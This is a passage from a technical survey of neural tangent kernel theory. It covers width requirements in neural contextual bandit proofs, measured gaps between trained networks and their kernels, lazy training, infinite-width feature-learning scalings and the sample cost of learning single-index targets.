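The lower limit on τ is the failure probability in Cao and Gu's version, rewritten as a condition on τ. The upper limit uses (log m)^(−3/2) for both lemmas, although Cao and Gu's Lemma B.3 has (log m)^(−3). NeuralUCB's proof takes one norm over all the weights, while Cao and Gu take a separate norm for each layer, so the gradient bound becomes √(mL) instead of √m.

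With constants of 1, the travelled distance 2√(T/(mλ)) fits below the upper limit once m is at least 4TL¹²(log m)³/λ. For T = 10,000, L = 2 and λ = 1 this is about 4 × 10¹². Other steps need far more width. The trained weights must stay close to the ridge regression solution for the starting gradients, and the linearisation errors push the two apart by order m^(−2/3)(T/λ)^(5/3)L^(7/2), ignoring logarithms. Keeping this gap below √(T/(mλ)) requires

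m ≥ (T/λ)⁷ L²¹,

which is the condition in the paper apart from (log m)³ and a constant. At T = 10,000 and λ = 1, the factor T⁷ alone is 10²⁸. The gap also enters the confidence bound, multiplied by √m and by a factor of up to λ + TL. Making it negligible there raises the power of T to 16. The regret theorem itself only asks for a width polynomial in T and the other quantities. A larger λ lowers the requirement, but also raises the regret bound.

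The NeuralUCB proof uses the Cao and Gu lemmas for an initialisation they do not literally cover. Cao and Gu assume that all starting weights are independent, whereas NeuralUCB starts from two identical copies of a half-width network whose outputs cancel, with zeros in the weight blocks that connect them. The lemmas probably still hold, since each copy is an ordinary He-initialised network, but the NeuralUCB paper does not give the argument.

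### The effective dimension

Applying linear bandit theory directly to the gradient features would give a regret bound that grows with the number of weights, which is useless for a wide network. NeuralUCB's bound instead depends on the eigenvalues of H. Let D be the sum of log(1 + μ/λ) over all eigenvalues μ of H. The effective dimension is

d̃ = D / log(1 + TK/λ),

and it roughly counts the eigenvalues well above λ. If H has 10 equal eigenvalues that sum to TK = 40,000 and the rest are zero, then d̃ is 7.8 at λ = 1. If H is the identity matrix, so that no context is informative about any other, d̃ is about 2,600.

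If each retraining runs long enough, the regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

3√T · √(D + 2) · (ν√(D + 2 + 2 log(1/δ)) + 2√λ · S) + 1,

where ν measures the noise in the rewards and S is any number no smaller than √(2hᵀH⁻¹h). If S and the noise are constants, the bound is of order d̃√T up to logarithms. For linear rewards in d dimensions, the corresponding classical bound is d√T.

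### The same pattern in other proofs

NeuralUCB inverts a matrix with as many rows as the network has weights. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* avoids this with Neural-LinUCB, which computes the exploration bonus only from the output of the last hidden layer, a vector of length d. The proof treats that layer as a network with d outputs and applies Lemmas 4.4 and B.3 to each output. It also applies the near-linearity result to each output. Here the width condition has the same form as in Cao and Gu's gradient-descent paper, with L⁻⁵ instead of L⁻⁶ in the radius limit.

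On the Statlog dataset, Neural-LinUCB took 783 seconds to run 15,000 rounds, while NeuralUCB took 19,028. However, Neural-LinUCB's regret bound has an additional term of order T · m^(−1/6) · E, where E measures the mismatch between the true rewards and the network's predictions in the norm defined by H⁻¹. If E stays constant, which the paper assumes but does not prove, a width of T³ makes this term of order √T. The theorem's width condition depends on T only through logarithms, but one of its lemmas again requires the kernel to be accurate to λ₀/(2TK), which brings the factor T⁴K⁴ back into the width requirement.

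*Offline Neural Contextual Bandits* (Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) studies the case where the algorithm has only a fixed log of past choices. Its algorithm, NeuraLCB, subtracts the bonus instead of adding it, so it avoids actions that the log covers poorly. It takes one SGD step per logged example instead of retraining. The proof uses Lemma 4.1 for the whole network and Lemma B.3 layer by layer, with Cao and Gu's original power of −3. It also uses the gradient comparison.

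The theorem gives an error bound that shrinks like √(d̃/n) for n logged examples, but the printed proof appears to lose a factor of √m. The radius of its confidence region already contains 1/√m, and the proof then computes the bonus with gradients divided by √m again. With the factor restored and λ fixed, the bound grows with n instead of shrinking. The problem is in the bandit argument and does not affect the borrowed lemmas.

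Bae and Lee (2026), in *Neural Logistic Bandits*, study rewards that are either 0 or 1, such as clicks. They take the lemmas from NeuralUCB's appendix, not directly from Cao and Gu. They replace the window for τ with a fixed value, 3√(t/(mλₜ)), where λₜ is a penalty that changes each round, and they turn the window's limits into one condition on the width m.

An earlier regret bound for this problem was of order κd̃√T, where 1/κ is the smallest possible variance of a reward. Bae and Lee reduce the leading term to d̃√(T/κ*), where 1/κ* is the average reward variance for the best actions. If every click probability is about 1%, both κ and κ* are about 100, so the factor multiplying d̃√T falls from about 100 to about 0.1. Their bound also contains terms such as κd̃², which do not grow with √T but can dominate when T is small.

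Outside bandits, Frei, Cao and Gu (2019) extended the approach to deep residual networks in *Algorithm-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Deep Residual Networks*. They scale each layer's correction by about 1/L, which lets the lemmas hold at a width that grows only logarithmically with depth.

### Widths in the proofs and in the experiments

The table compares the exponent of the number of rounds T (or of logged examples n) in the width conditions with the networks used in the experiments. The entry for NeuraLCB assumes that the printed proof is correct.

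| Algorithm | Power of T or n in the required width | Width in experiments | Rounds or examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | 7 to keep the weights in the ball, 16 for the full bound | 20 and 100 | 10,000 and 15,000 |
| Neural-LinUCB | 4 | 2,000 | 15,000 |
| NeuraLCB | 10 | 20 and 100 | up to 10,000 and 15,000 |
| NeuralLog-UCB (Bae and Lee) | 16 | 20 | 2,000 |

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the gap in a footnote, calling their width condition "likely not tight". Their smaller network is also too small for the proof, whatever the constants. It has 420 weights, while 10,000 rounds with four actions produce 40,000 contexts. A linear model with 420 features cannot match arbitrary rewards at 40,000 points, so the proof step that allows any reward function fails.

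The algorithms in the experiments also differ from those in the theorems. NeuralUCB's theorem requires the user to supply S, which depends on the unknown rewards. In the experiments, Zhou and colleagues replaced γ with a constant and reported results for the best constant found in a search. They retrained the network only every 50 or 100 rounds, and on real data they kept only the diagonal of Z. NeuralUCB had clearly lower regret than the linear methods on nearly all tasks, but the theorem does not explain this.

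In the same experiments, NeuralUCB performed better than NeuralUCB₀, a variant with a comparable regret guarantee that keeps the starting gradients fixed and updates only a linear model on them. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues likewise found that linear models on the untrained network's gradients barely worked on any of their datasets. Neither result tests the limiting kernel itself, because these gradients approximate it poorly at widths of 20 and 100. But both suggest that the trained networks gain from something the proofs treat as an error term.

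### When the regret bound is empty

Even when the network is wide enough, the bound may exceed T, the largest possible regret when rewards lie between 0 and 1. One example is NeuralUCB's synthetic setting, which has 20-dimensional contexts, K = 4 and T = 10,000. Suppose the 40,000 contexts are random points on the unit sphere and L = 2. The constant, linear and quadratic parts of the kernel then produce 1 eigenvalue of about 13,000, 20 of about 1,500 and 209 of about 58. At λ = 1, these eigenvalues alone contribute about 1,000 to D, so d̃ is at least 95.

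If the expected reward is (a · x)² for a unit vector a, which is an easy function for this kernel, the bound on polynomial labels by Arora, Du and colleagues allows S = 8.5 for any number of contexts. With noise ν = 1 and δ = 1%, the regret bound is about 460,000, while the maximum possible regret is 10,000. The bound would fall below T only after about 20 million rounds, even if D stopped growing.

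S also grows when the rewards are harder to learn. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues give a general bound of √(TK/λ₀) on √(hᵀH⁻¹h), which makes NeuralUCB's regret bound larger than T for any number of rounds. If the expected reward at each context is an independent coin flip between 0 and 1, then hᵀH⁻¹h is at least of order TK. No algorithm could learn such rewards, so the regret bound should be vacuous in that case. The guarantee for "any bounded reward function" is still weaker than it sounds, because it is useful only if S grows slowly enough with T, which is an assumption about the rewards.

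Deb and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, showing that existing regret bounds for neural bandits either grow linearly with T in the worst case or assume that contexts are independent draws from one distribution. The usual reply is that S stays bounded if the reward function has a bounded norm in the kernel's function space, and that d̃ grows only logarithmically with T if the eigenvalues of H decay fast enough. Both conditions can hold, but they are assumptions about the problem that the theorem does not guarantee.

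Deb and colleagues also propose a fix that avoids the effective dimension. They reduce the bandit problem to predicting rewards one at a time, and add a small random perturbation to the network's predictions, which gives the loss a unique minimum. For wide networks, their regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors.

Repeated contexts cause a smaller problem, because two identical contexts make H singular, so λ₀ is zero and the theorems do not apply as stated. Bae and Lee lowered the effective dimension in some of their experiments by reusing as few as 10 context vectors, which violates their own assumption. Their algorithm still had the lowest regret in those experiments. The likely fix is to count each distinct context once when matching the rewards, which is the step that needs H to be invertible.

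## Measured comparisons of trained networks with their kernels

In the bandit experiments, networks that kept updating their gradients outperformed linear models built on the gradients at initialisation, which suggests that real training leaves the kernel regime. The statement that a network "behaves like its kernel" combines three claims, which experiments have to test separately.

The strongest claim is that the kernel stays constant during training, which experimenters check by computing the kernel matrix at different times. A weaker claim is that kernel regression reaches the same test error as the network. This can be true even if the kernel changes, because two models can make the same number of mistakes on different images. The kernel may also change a great deal during training while its final version still describes the function the network has learned.

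### Kernel regression on CIFAR-10

Arora and colleagues ran the first large test of the claim about test error, using an exact algorithm for the limiting kernel of convolutional networks. The algorithm needs a lot of computation because it compares every position in one image with every position in the other, about a million pairs of positions per layer for CIFAR-10. They trained matching finite networks without batch normalisation or altered copies of the images, since the kernel has no counterpart to either. Some of the networks use global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions before the last layer. The table gives test accuracy.

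| Layers | Network | Kernel | Network with pooling | Kernel with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

The kernel is more accurate than the trained network only at shallow depths. Without pooling, the kernel's accuracy barely changes as depth increases, while the network's rises by more than 15 percentage points. Arora and colleagues summarised the gap as 5 to 6 points and concluded that finite width has benefits that kernel-regime theory does not explain.

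*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) varies both the training method and the architecture. Its baseline networks are trained with squared loss and a small constant step size, as in the theory. The fully connected network has three layers of 2,048 neurons, and the convolutional networks have eight layers of 512 channels. Computing the kernel of the whole dataset for the pooled architecture took about 1,200 GPU hours. The table shows the results for networks in the parameterisation common in NTK papers.

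| | Fully connected | Convolutional | Convolutional with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline network | 46.2% | 60.7% | 80.6% |
| Average of 64 baseline networks | 58.1% | 71.3% | 85.2% |
| Neural tangent kernel | 58.3% | 66.8% | 77.0% |
| Network with all training techniques | 69.4% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Kernel with comparable techniques | 61.5% | 70.5% | 83.7% |

The fully connected kernel beats a single baseline network by 12 points but only matches the average of 64 networks. The theory predicts this, because averaging removes the random term from each network's starting weights. Subtracting the network's starting output, which also reduces the randomness, raised accuracy from 46.2% to 51.7%. Wide fully connected networks trained with small steps are therefore the best case for the theory, at least for accuracy.

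"All training techniques" means randomly flipped and shifted images, weight decay, larger steps and early stopping. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero and away from their starting values, which takes even a wide network out of the kernel regime. Steps above a critical size do the same. The comparable techniques for the kernels are altered images and ZCA whitening, a pre-processing step that removes correlations between pixels.

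These techniques had the largest effect on the convolutional network without pooling. Its accuracy rose by 25 points, nearly reaching that of the pooled network, while its kernel stayed 13 points behind the pooled kernel. Pooling makes a network largely insensitive to small shifts of the image. Without pooling, the network has to learn this insensitivity from data, and Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues think it can do so only far from the kernel regime. When they shifted the test images, a wide network without pooling lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, but a narrower network with weight decay lost it much more slowly.

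The kernel that corresponds to training only the last layer usually did slightly better than the neural tangent kernel, for example 78.0% accuracy against 77.0% with pooling. So in the kernel regime, training the earlier layers generally brought no gain on these images, although training them is the usual reason for using a deep network.

The gap that Arora and colleagues measured now looks less like a fixed property of finite width. ZCA whitening alone raises the pooled kernel's accuracy to 83.2%, within one or two points of networks trained on the same images. For the architecture without pooling, the full set of techniques widens the gap to 15 points. The gap depends on how much of the image structure the architecture already contains and on how far training departs from the procedure the theory assumes.

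The linearised version of a finite network can perform worse than both the network and the limiting kernel. With pooling, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues could not get the linearised network above 90% training accuracy in more than 10 million steps, and its test accuracy was about 70%. Pooling increases the ratio of the largest to the smallest kernel eigenvalues by a factor of about 1,024, the number of pixels, so the linear model learns some patterns extremely slowly.

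### Huang and Yau's equations for a changing kernel

Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, suggest that the gap arises because the kernel of a finite network changes during training. They derive equations for this change. A kernel value K(x, x′) is a function of the weights, and gradient flow on the average squared loss moves the weights along the training gradients. The chain rule then gives

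dK(x, x′)/dt = −(1/n) · (e₁K₃(x, x′, x₁) + … + eₙK₃(x, x′, xₙ)),

where eᵢ is the error on example i and K₃(x, x′, x″) = ∇K(x, x′) · ∇f(x″). The function K₃ measures how much a training step on x″ alters the effect that a step on x′ has on the output at x. It changes too, at a rate set by a kernel K₄ of four inputs, and so on without end. Huang and Yau call this infinite set of equations the neural tangent hierarchy.

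At the start of training, every kernel in the hierarchy depends only on the architecture and the random weights. Unlike the limiting kernel, a finite network's kernel comes to depend on the labels, through the errors, as the network trains.

K₄ is of order 1/m up to logarithmic factors. K₃ is also of this order at initialisation, because its leading terms have random signs and mostly cancel. The kernel therefore changes at a rate of at most order (1 + t)/m at time t, which proves the 1/m scaling that Lee, Xiao and colleagues had measured.

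A linear network with the single input x = 1 shows the mechanism. Let f = (1/√m) · (a₁w₁ + … + aₘwₘ), with standard Gaussian starting weights. Its kernel K is the sum of all the squared weights divided by m, which starts near 2. Here K₃ = 4f/m and K₄ = 4K/m, and the equations for K and f together imply that K² − 4f²/m never changes. If training moves the output from 0 to a label y, the kernel ends at

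K = 2√(1 + y²/m).

With m = 1,000 neurons and a label of y = 1, the kernel grows by 0.05%. It grows by 41% only if y is √m, or about 32. A network can therefore leave the kernel regime if it is narrow or has to produce large outputs.

Huang and Yau truncate the hierarchy to make it usable, holding the kernel of p inputs constant. Setting p = 2 gives the ordinary kernel regime, with the network's kernel fixed at its initial value, while p = 3 lets that kernel change during training. At a fixed training time, the approximation error shrinks like m^(−p/2), where m is the width. Following training until the data are fitted requires a width well above n^(7/2) for p = 2 and well above n³ for p = 3, ignoring the dependence on the smallest eigenvalue. For 50,000 examples, n^(7/2) is about 3 × 10¹⁶ neurons and n³ is about 10¹⁴. Storing K₃ for that many examples would also take about 10¹⁴ numbers.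 The same estimates reduce the width needed to prove convergence from n⁴/λ⁴, in the proof by Du, Lee and colleagues, to n³/λ³.

Huang and Yau call their explanation of the accuracy gap likely but do not prove it. The hierarchy gives the size of the kernel's change but does not show whether that change lowers test error. Their theorem covers fully connected networks with smooth activations, while Arora and colleagues measured the gap in convolutional ReLU networks. The fully connected baselines above did worse than their infinite-width kernel, so finite width is not an advantage by itself.

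### How fast the kernel changes in standard training

In ordinary training the kernel changes by far more than a correction of order 1/m. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked the kernel's rotation in ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network, as it trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They used standard settings, including momentum and a starting step size of 0.1. Matveev and colleagues later also measured the kernel's rotation, for convolutional networks.

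The kernel turned very quickly in the first two or three epochs (passes through the data), then at a slower, steady rate. The slowdown also appeared in a run with a constant step size, so the usual step-size cuts did not cause it. Fort and colleagues also made two copies of a partly trained network and continued training them with different random batches. Copies made in the first epochs ended in separate low-loss regions, with higher error on the straight line between them. Copies made after two or three epochs, about when the kernel slowed, ended in the same region.

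To find out when the kernel becomes useful, they trained the network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, and continued training the linear model. Switching after three or four epochs gave a final error at least three times lower than switching at the start, which is the classic kernel regime. When they switched at epoch 30 to 90, the linear model matched a network trained normally for all 200 epochs.

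Large steps caused only part of the early gap. Fort and colleagues continued training the real network with a step size of 0.001, a hundred times smaller than usual. The network still beat the linear model when the switch came in the first few epochs, but not when it came later. The linear approximation thus describes slow training well from a partly trained network, but not from random weights.

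Huang and Deng describe how, under full-batch gradient descent, the largest curvature of the loss rises during training until it reaches 2 divided by the step size, where gradient descent becomes unstable. Once the errors are small, the largest curvature of the squared loss equals the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, up to a constant factor. This eigenvalue would stay fixed if the kernel were constant, so the rise in curvature is a sign that the kernel is growing.

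More recent measurements on a transformer fit the same pattern. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) followed the kernel of a vision transformer on 10 fixed training points over 800 epochs. The kernel's distance from a reference kernel fell sharply in the first 50 epochs, and heatmaps of the kernel looked almost identical from epoch 219 onwards. The paper presents this as confirmation that the kernel stabilises quickly, whereas in NTK theory the kernel hardly moves from its starting value. Ten points are a small sample, and a heatmap might not show a slow drift like the one Fort and colleagues measured.

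### The final kernel and the learned function

Fort and colleagues' linear model starts from the network's current function, not from zero, so their result does not show that the learned function is kernel regression with a later kernel. By epoch 90 the network already classifies most images correctly, and linear training with the late kernel only has to improve on that. They also stopped the linear training at the point of lowest test error, which favours the linear model.

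The output equation shows why the final kernel need not describe the function. For gradient flow on the squared loss, adding up the changes over a training run of length T gives

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − ∫₀ᵀ (e₁(t)K_t(x, x₁) + … + eₙ(t)K_t(x, xₙ)) dt,

where K_t is the kernel at time t. Each kernel counts in proportion to the errors at that time. The errors are largest early on, when the kernel is changing fastest, and close to zero at the end. The final kernel therefore contributes almost nothing to this sum.

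The function learned by a ReLU network without biases is nevertheless always exactly linear in the final gradient features. With all L layers trained, the identity behind Ji and Telgarsky's proof becomes f(x) = ∇f(x) · W/L, where W lists all the weights. Kernel regression might still not recover this function, because it finds the smallest feature weights that fit the training outputs, and W/L may be larger. A direct test would fit the final kernel to the network's outputs on the training inputs and compare the two models' predictions on new ones. Fort and colleagues did not make that comparison.

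However, the linear model's low error did not always carry over to the network. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the linear model reached low error after a late enough switch, but when they put its weights back into the network, the network's accuracy did not improve. At those weights, the linear model no longer approximated the network.

### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained model on a new, usually smaller task. If the model nearly solves the task from the outset, the errors are small, so the weights move little and the kernel should change little. Cao and Gu's lemmas do not apply here because they assume independent Gaussian starting weights, while fine-tuning starts from weights produced by earlier training. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves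 that the kernel also stays stable from a pretrained start if the network is wide enough. The result covers transformer decoders, the architecture of most current language models.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They used 14 text classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. A prompt turned each task into filling in a word. To judge the sentiment of a review, for instance, the model chose between "great" and "terrible". Malladi and colleagues checked three properties:

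- Kernel regression with the pretrained model's gradients reaches at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.
- The linear approximation at the fine-tuned weights recovers at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- The kernel entries before and after fine-tuning differ by less than 2 on average, in relative terms.

The kernel matched fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 tasks consistently passed all the tests. On SST-2, a sentiment task for film reviews, the kernel reached 88.3% and fine-tuning 89.0% with 16 examples per class. On TREC, a task of sorting questions into six types, the kernel reached 56.0% and fine-tuning 80.3%. Without a prompt, the kernel fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3 points. Malladi and colleagues suspect that an unnatural prompt, such as the bare colon they used for TREC, forces the model to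 change more.

The thresholds are loose, and Malladi and colleagues call them manual choices. A linear model that missed almost half of the improvement would pass the second test, and a kernel whose entries had all doubled would pass the third. On five of the six tasks that compare two sentences, the kernel fell further behind fine-tuning when the training set grew from 16 to 64 examples per class. On SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the gap grew from 7.9 to 11.8 points. The results are good evidence that fine-tuning on a few dozen examples is in the kernel regime, but weaker evidence for fine-tuning on thousands.

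Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, directly measured the gap between a fine-tuned model and its linearised counterpart. They also used RoBERTa-base, but fine-tuned it with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to some of them. To keep the weights near their pretrained values, they added the same penalty as Plenk and colleagues, with strength λ. The table shows their SST-2 results for some of the values of λ they tried.

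| Penalty λ | Distance from pretrained weights | Gap between model and linearised version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.519 | 2.791 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.589 | 3.397 | 92.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 3.331 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 0.336 | 2.303 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.292 | 1.712 | 89.3% |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that a stronger penalty brings the model closer to its linearised version with little loss of accuracy. Their measurements support this only modestly. A weak penalty widened the gap between the two models. At λ = 10 the weights stayed 7.5 times closer to their pretrained values than without a penalty, but the gap shrank by only 17%. If the gap came only from the network's curvature, it should have fallen roughly with the square of that distance. Their theorem does not predict such a fall either, since its bound on the gap grows with training time and does not go to zero however strong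 the penalty is.

They also propose using the kernel's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, to predict performance before fine-tuning. They computed it from 32 examples after adding a small constant to every eigenvalue. Across four tasks, a higher condition number went with lower accuracy. Within a task, it predicted accuracy poorly. On Yelp reviews, the condition number ranged from 39 to 4,167 depending on which weights were trained, but accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%.

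Fine-tuning on a few examples with a well-chosen prompt thus appears to be closer to the kernel regime than standard training from random weights, where the kernel changes most in the first epochs. The comparison is indirect, because Fort and colleagues trained image networks and neither RoBERTa study tracked a language model's kernel during pretraining. Even where the pretrained model's kernel describes fine-tuning well, it is useful because of features the model learned during pretraining, which a kernel fixed at random initialisation does not contain.

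## What a fixed kernel cannot learn

A network keeps its starting kernel if small changes to its weights are enough to fit the data, which depends on the scale of the network's output. Width matters mainly because the usual formulas for the output make its scale grow with width. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach made this argument for any differentiable model in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018).

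### Lazy training as a matter of scale

Let h be the list of a model's outputs on the training inputs, y the labels, and ½‖h − y‖² the loss. Write J for the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and Q for the second derivatives. The gradient of the loss has length of about ‖J‖ · ‖h − y‖. A gradient step of size η therefore lowers the loss by a fraction of about 2η‖J‖², and changes J by a fraction of at most about η‖h − y‖ · ‖Q‖. Training is lazy if the loss falls much faster than J changes, which (dropping the factor 2) means that

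κ = ‖h − y‖ · ‖Q‖/‖J‖²

is much smaller than 1. Multiplying the model's output by a factor α multiplies both J and Q by α, so the ratio ‖Q‖/‖J‖² shrinks like 1/α. The error ‖αh − y‖ would normally grow with α, but it stays fixed if the starting output is zero. One can ensure this with coupled initialisation or by subtracting the starting output from the model. A centred model of this kind becomes lazy for large α, whatever its width.

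Even a model with a single weight can be lazy. Suppose the model α(w² − 1) starts at w = 1, where its output is zero, and is trained to output 3. Then κ is 3/(2α). With α = 1, the weight has to reach 2, and the derivative doubles on the way. With α = 100, the weight has to reach about 1.015, and the derivative grows by 1.5%, so the linear approximation is nearly exact.

Chizat and colleagues prove that a centred model stays within order 1/α of its linearised version over a fixed training time. For the squared loss, the gap after K gradient steps of normal size is at most about K²κ times the starting error. If the linearised model can fit any labels, the gap stays of order 1/α however long training runs. If the linearised model cannot fit the data, lazy training still converges, but generally to a local minimum, because better weights may lie further away than the weights move in lazy training.

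For one hidden layer, the criterion also shows where width comes in. Suppose the output is a factor α times a sum of m neurons with random starting weights. Then ‖J‖² is of order mα², because all neurons contribute to it. Each second derivative involves only one neuron, so ‖Q‖ is of order α. The error is of order 1 plus the starting output, which is about α√m. Together these give

κ of order 1/√m + 1/(mα).

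With the factor 1/√m from NTK theory, κ shrinks as the network gets wider. But with the factor 1/m, the second term stays at order 1 and the neurons still move however many there are. The infinite-width limit with this factor is called the mean-field limit.

Chizat and colleagues tested how lazy training affects test performance. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to match a smaller network with three hidden neurons, using 100-dimensional inputs. At a width of 50 and with 1,000 examples, the test loss rose with the size of the starting weights until it reached the level of the linearised model. When they increased the width instead, the test error stayed near zero if they scaled the output by 1/m but became high with 1/√m.

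They also multiplied the output of a standard convolutional network, VGG-11, by factors of up to 10 million and trained it on CIFAR-10. As the factor rose, accuracy fell and then levelled off, while a larger share of neurons kept the same on–off states. Widened networks in the lazy regime reached test accuracies of 61.7% (VGG-11) and 56.7% (ResNet-18), compared with 89.7% and 91.0% with normal training. Classical methods with fixed features reach 82% to 84%.

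These gaps of 28 to 34 points overstate what a fixed kernel loses. The lazy networks classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training images correctly, although a linear model with so many weights should be able to fit them all. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to the poor conditioning of the linearised model, a problem that exact kernel regression avoids. They do not dispute that sufficiently wide networks with standard initialisation are lazy, but they claim that networks that perform well are far from that limit.

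### Fixed kernel or feature learning at infinite width

For deep networks, the scale of the output is only one of several choices. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, consider a family of scalings in which the starting variance and step size of each weight matrix are powers of the width m. They call a scaling stable if the signals and outputs stay bounded as m grows, and trivial if the network's function does not change during training. They prove that in the infinite-width limit of every stable, non-trivial scaling, either the last hidden signals change by a non-vanishing amount, which is feature learning, or the network follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but never both.

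In a network without activation functions, f = V · (Wh), the gradient with respect to the square matrix W is the outer product of V and h. If only W is trained, one step on a single example with step size s changes the hidden signal Wh by about s(h · h)V and the output by about s(h · h)(V · V). If the entries of h are of order 1, h · h is of order m.

In the standard scaling, the entries of V have size 1/√m, so V · V is about 1. The output changes by sm, so s must be about 1/m to keep that change of order 1. Each entry of the hidden signal then changes by only 1/√m. If the entries of V instead have size 1/m, then V · V is 1/m. A step size of order 1 now changes both the output and every entry of the hidden signal by order 1, so the network has to change its features to change its output.

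Yang and Hu apply the same calculation to every layer. They call the resulting scaling maximal-update because it is the only stable scaling in the family in which every weight matrix contributes as much as possible to the change. The table omits constants and describes the weights as they appear in the network.

| | Standard | NTK | Maximal update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting variance, first matrix | 1 | 1 | 1 |
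| Starting variance, middle matrices | 1/m | 1/m | 1/m |
| Starting variance, last matrix | 1/m | 1/m | 1/m² |
| Step size, first matrix | 1/m | 1 | m |
| Step size, middle matrices | 1/m | 1/m | 1 |
| Step size, last matrix | 1/m | 1/m | 1/m |
| Size of the starting output | 1 | 1 | 1/√m |
| Change in each entry of the last hidden signal | 1/√m | 1/√m | 1 |
| Infinite-width limit | Fixed kernel | Fixed kernel | Feature learning |

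Cao and Gu's network belongs in the NTK column. Its signals have length 1 instead of entries of order 1, and its step size is proportional to 1/m, but converting the units gives exactly the variances and step sizes listed in that column.

The maximal-update column gives a recipe for setting variances and step sizes that works at any finite width. For ReLU networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, Yang and Hu found that the largest usable step size shrank like 1/m in the standard scaling and stayed constant in theirs.

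The theorem assumes tanh or a smooth version of ReLU, and a number of training steps that does not grow with the width. It classifies only infinite-width limits, so finite networks can fall between its classes, and under the standard scaling they do learn features. At infinite width, a network in the kernel regime ends pretraining with essentially the same features it had at random initialisation. Yang and Hu prove that fine-tuning it on a new task is no better than starting from random weights, even if all layers are trained.

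Yang and Hu tested the infinite-width limits on word embeddings and on recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. The feature-learning limits beat both the kernel baselines and finite networks, and the finite networks approached them as width grew. The feature learner's word embeddings separated American cities from states, while the kernel's were essentially random. The experiments used networks without activation functions, whose limit has a simple formula, so the results are weaker evidence about the non-linear networks that people train.

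### A target that depends on one direction

Feature learning should help most when the labels depend on a few input directions that are not built into the kernel. The simplest such target is the single-index model g(u · x), where u is an unknown unit vector in d dimensions and g is a function of one variable.

The NTK of a fully connected network with independent Gaussian weights is rotation-invariant, so rotating both inputs together leaves its value unchanged. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) studied such kernels for inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions. They proved that with fewer than about d^(ℓ+1) examples, no method based on a rotation-invariant kernel predicts better than the best polynomial of degree ℓ. Kernel regression achieves this limit, so it learns the linear part of a target from about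 d examples, the quadratic part from about d², and so on.

Their example is the target x₁³ − 3x₁. On this sphere it is a purely cubic pattern, apart from a linear term that vanishes as d grows. The purely cubic patterns in d variables form a space of dimension

N = d(d + 1)(d + 2)/6 − d.

A kernel method's prediction is a weighted sum of n functions, one per training input, so its cubic part lies in a subspace of at most n dimensions. Because neither the training inputs nor the kernel has a preferred direction, this subspace captures on average at most a fraction n/N of the target's squared size. This bound holds even for weights chosen with knowledge of the target, so changing the loss function or penalty cannot help.

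For d = 100, N is 171,600, so 10,000 examples leave at least 94% of the squared error. For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images, N is about 4.8 billion, and 50,000 examples remove at most 0.001% of it. Width imposes a similar limit. Ghorbani and colleagues show that a linearised network with one hidden layer and far fewer than d² neurons cannot learn a cubic target even from unlimited data.

This agrees with the bound by Arora, Du and colleagues once the labels have a comparable size. In their bound, √(yᵀH⁻¹y) is at most 3p for labels (β · x)ᵖ, however many examples there are. For random inputs of length 1, β · x is typically about 1/√d, so the labels are of order d^(−p/2). Rescaling them to order 1 multiplies the square root by d^(p/2), so the bound is then informative only when n is at least of order dᵖ.

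The same 10,000 examples contain enough information to find the direction. The function x³ − 3x exceeds 2 in absolute value exactly when x does, and then has the same sign as x. About 455 of the examples have a label beyond ±2. At d = 100, multiplying each of these inputs by the sign of its label and averaging gives a vector with a component of about 2.4 along the first axis and a random remainder of length about 0.5, so the cosine of its angle to the true direction is about 0.98. It is then easy to fit the remaining function of one variable. This method requires noiseless labels and knowledge of the target that a network does not have.

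### How many examples a network needs

SGD has to find the true direction u from the gradient. For a neuron with unit weight vector w, let s = w · u be its overlap with u. At a random start, s is about 1/√d. With Gaussian inputs and the squared loss, the average pull towards u is proportional to s^(p−1), where p is the information exponent. This is the lowest nonzero degree in the expansion of g in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian. For x³ − 3x, which is itself a Hermite polynomial, p is 3, so the pull is of order 1/d and the neuron hardly moves at first.

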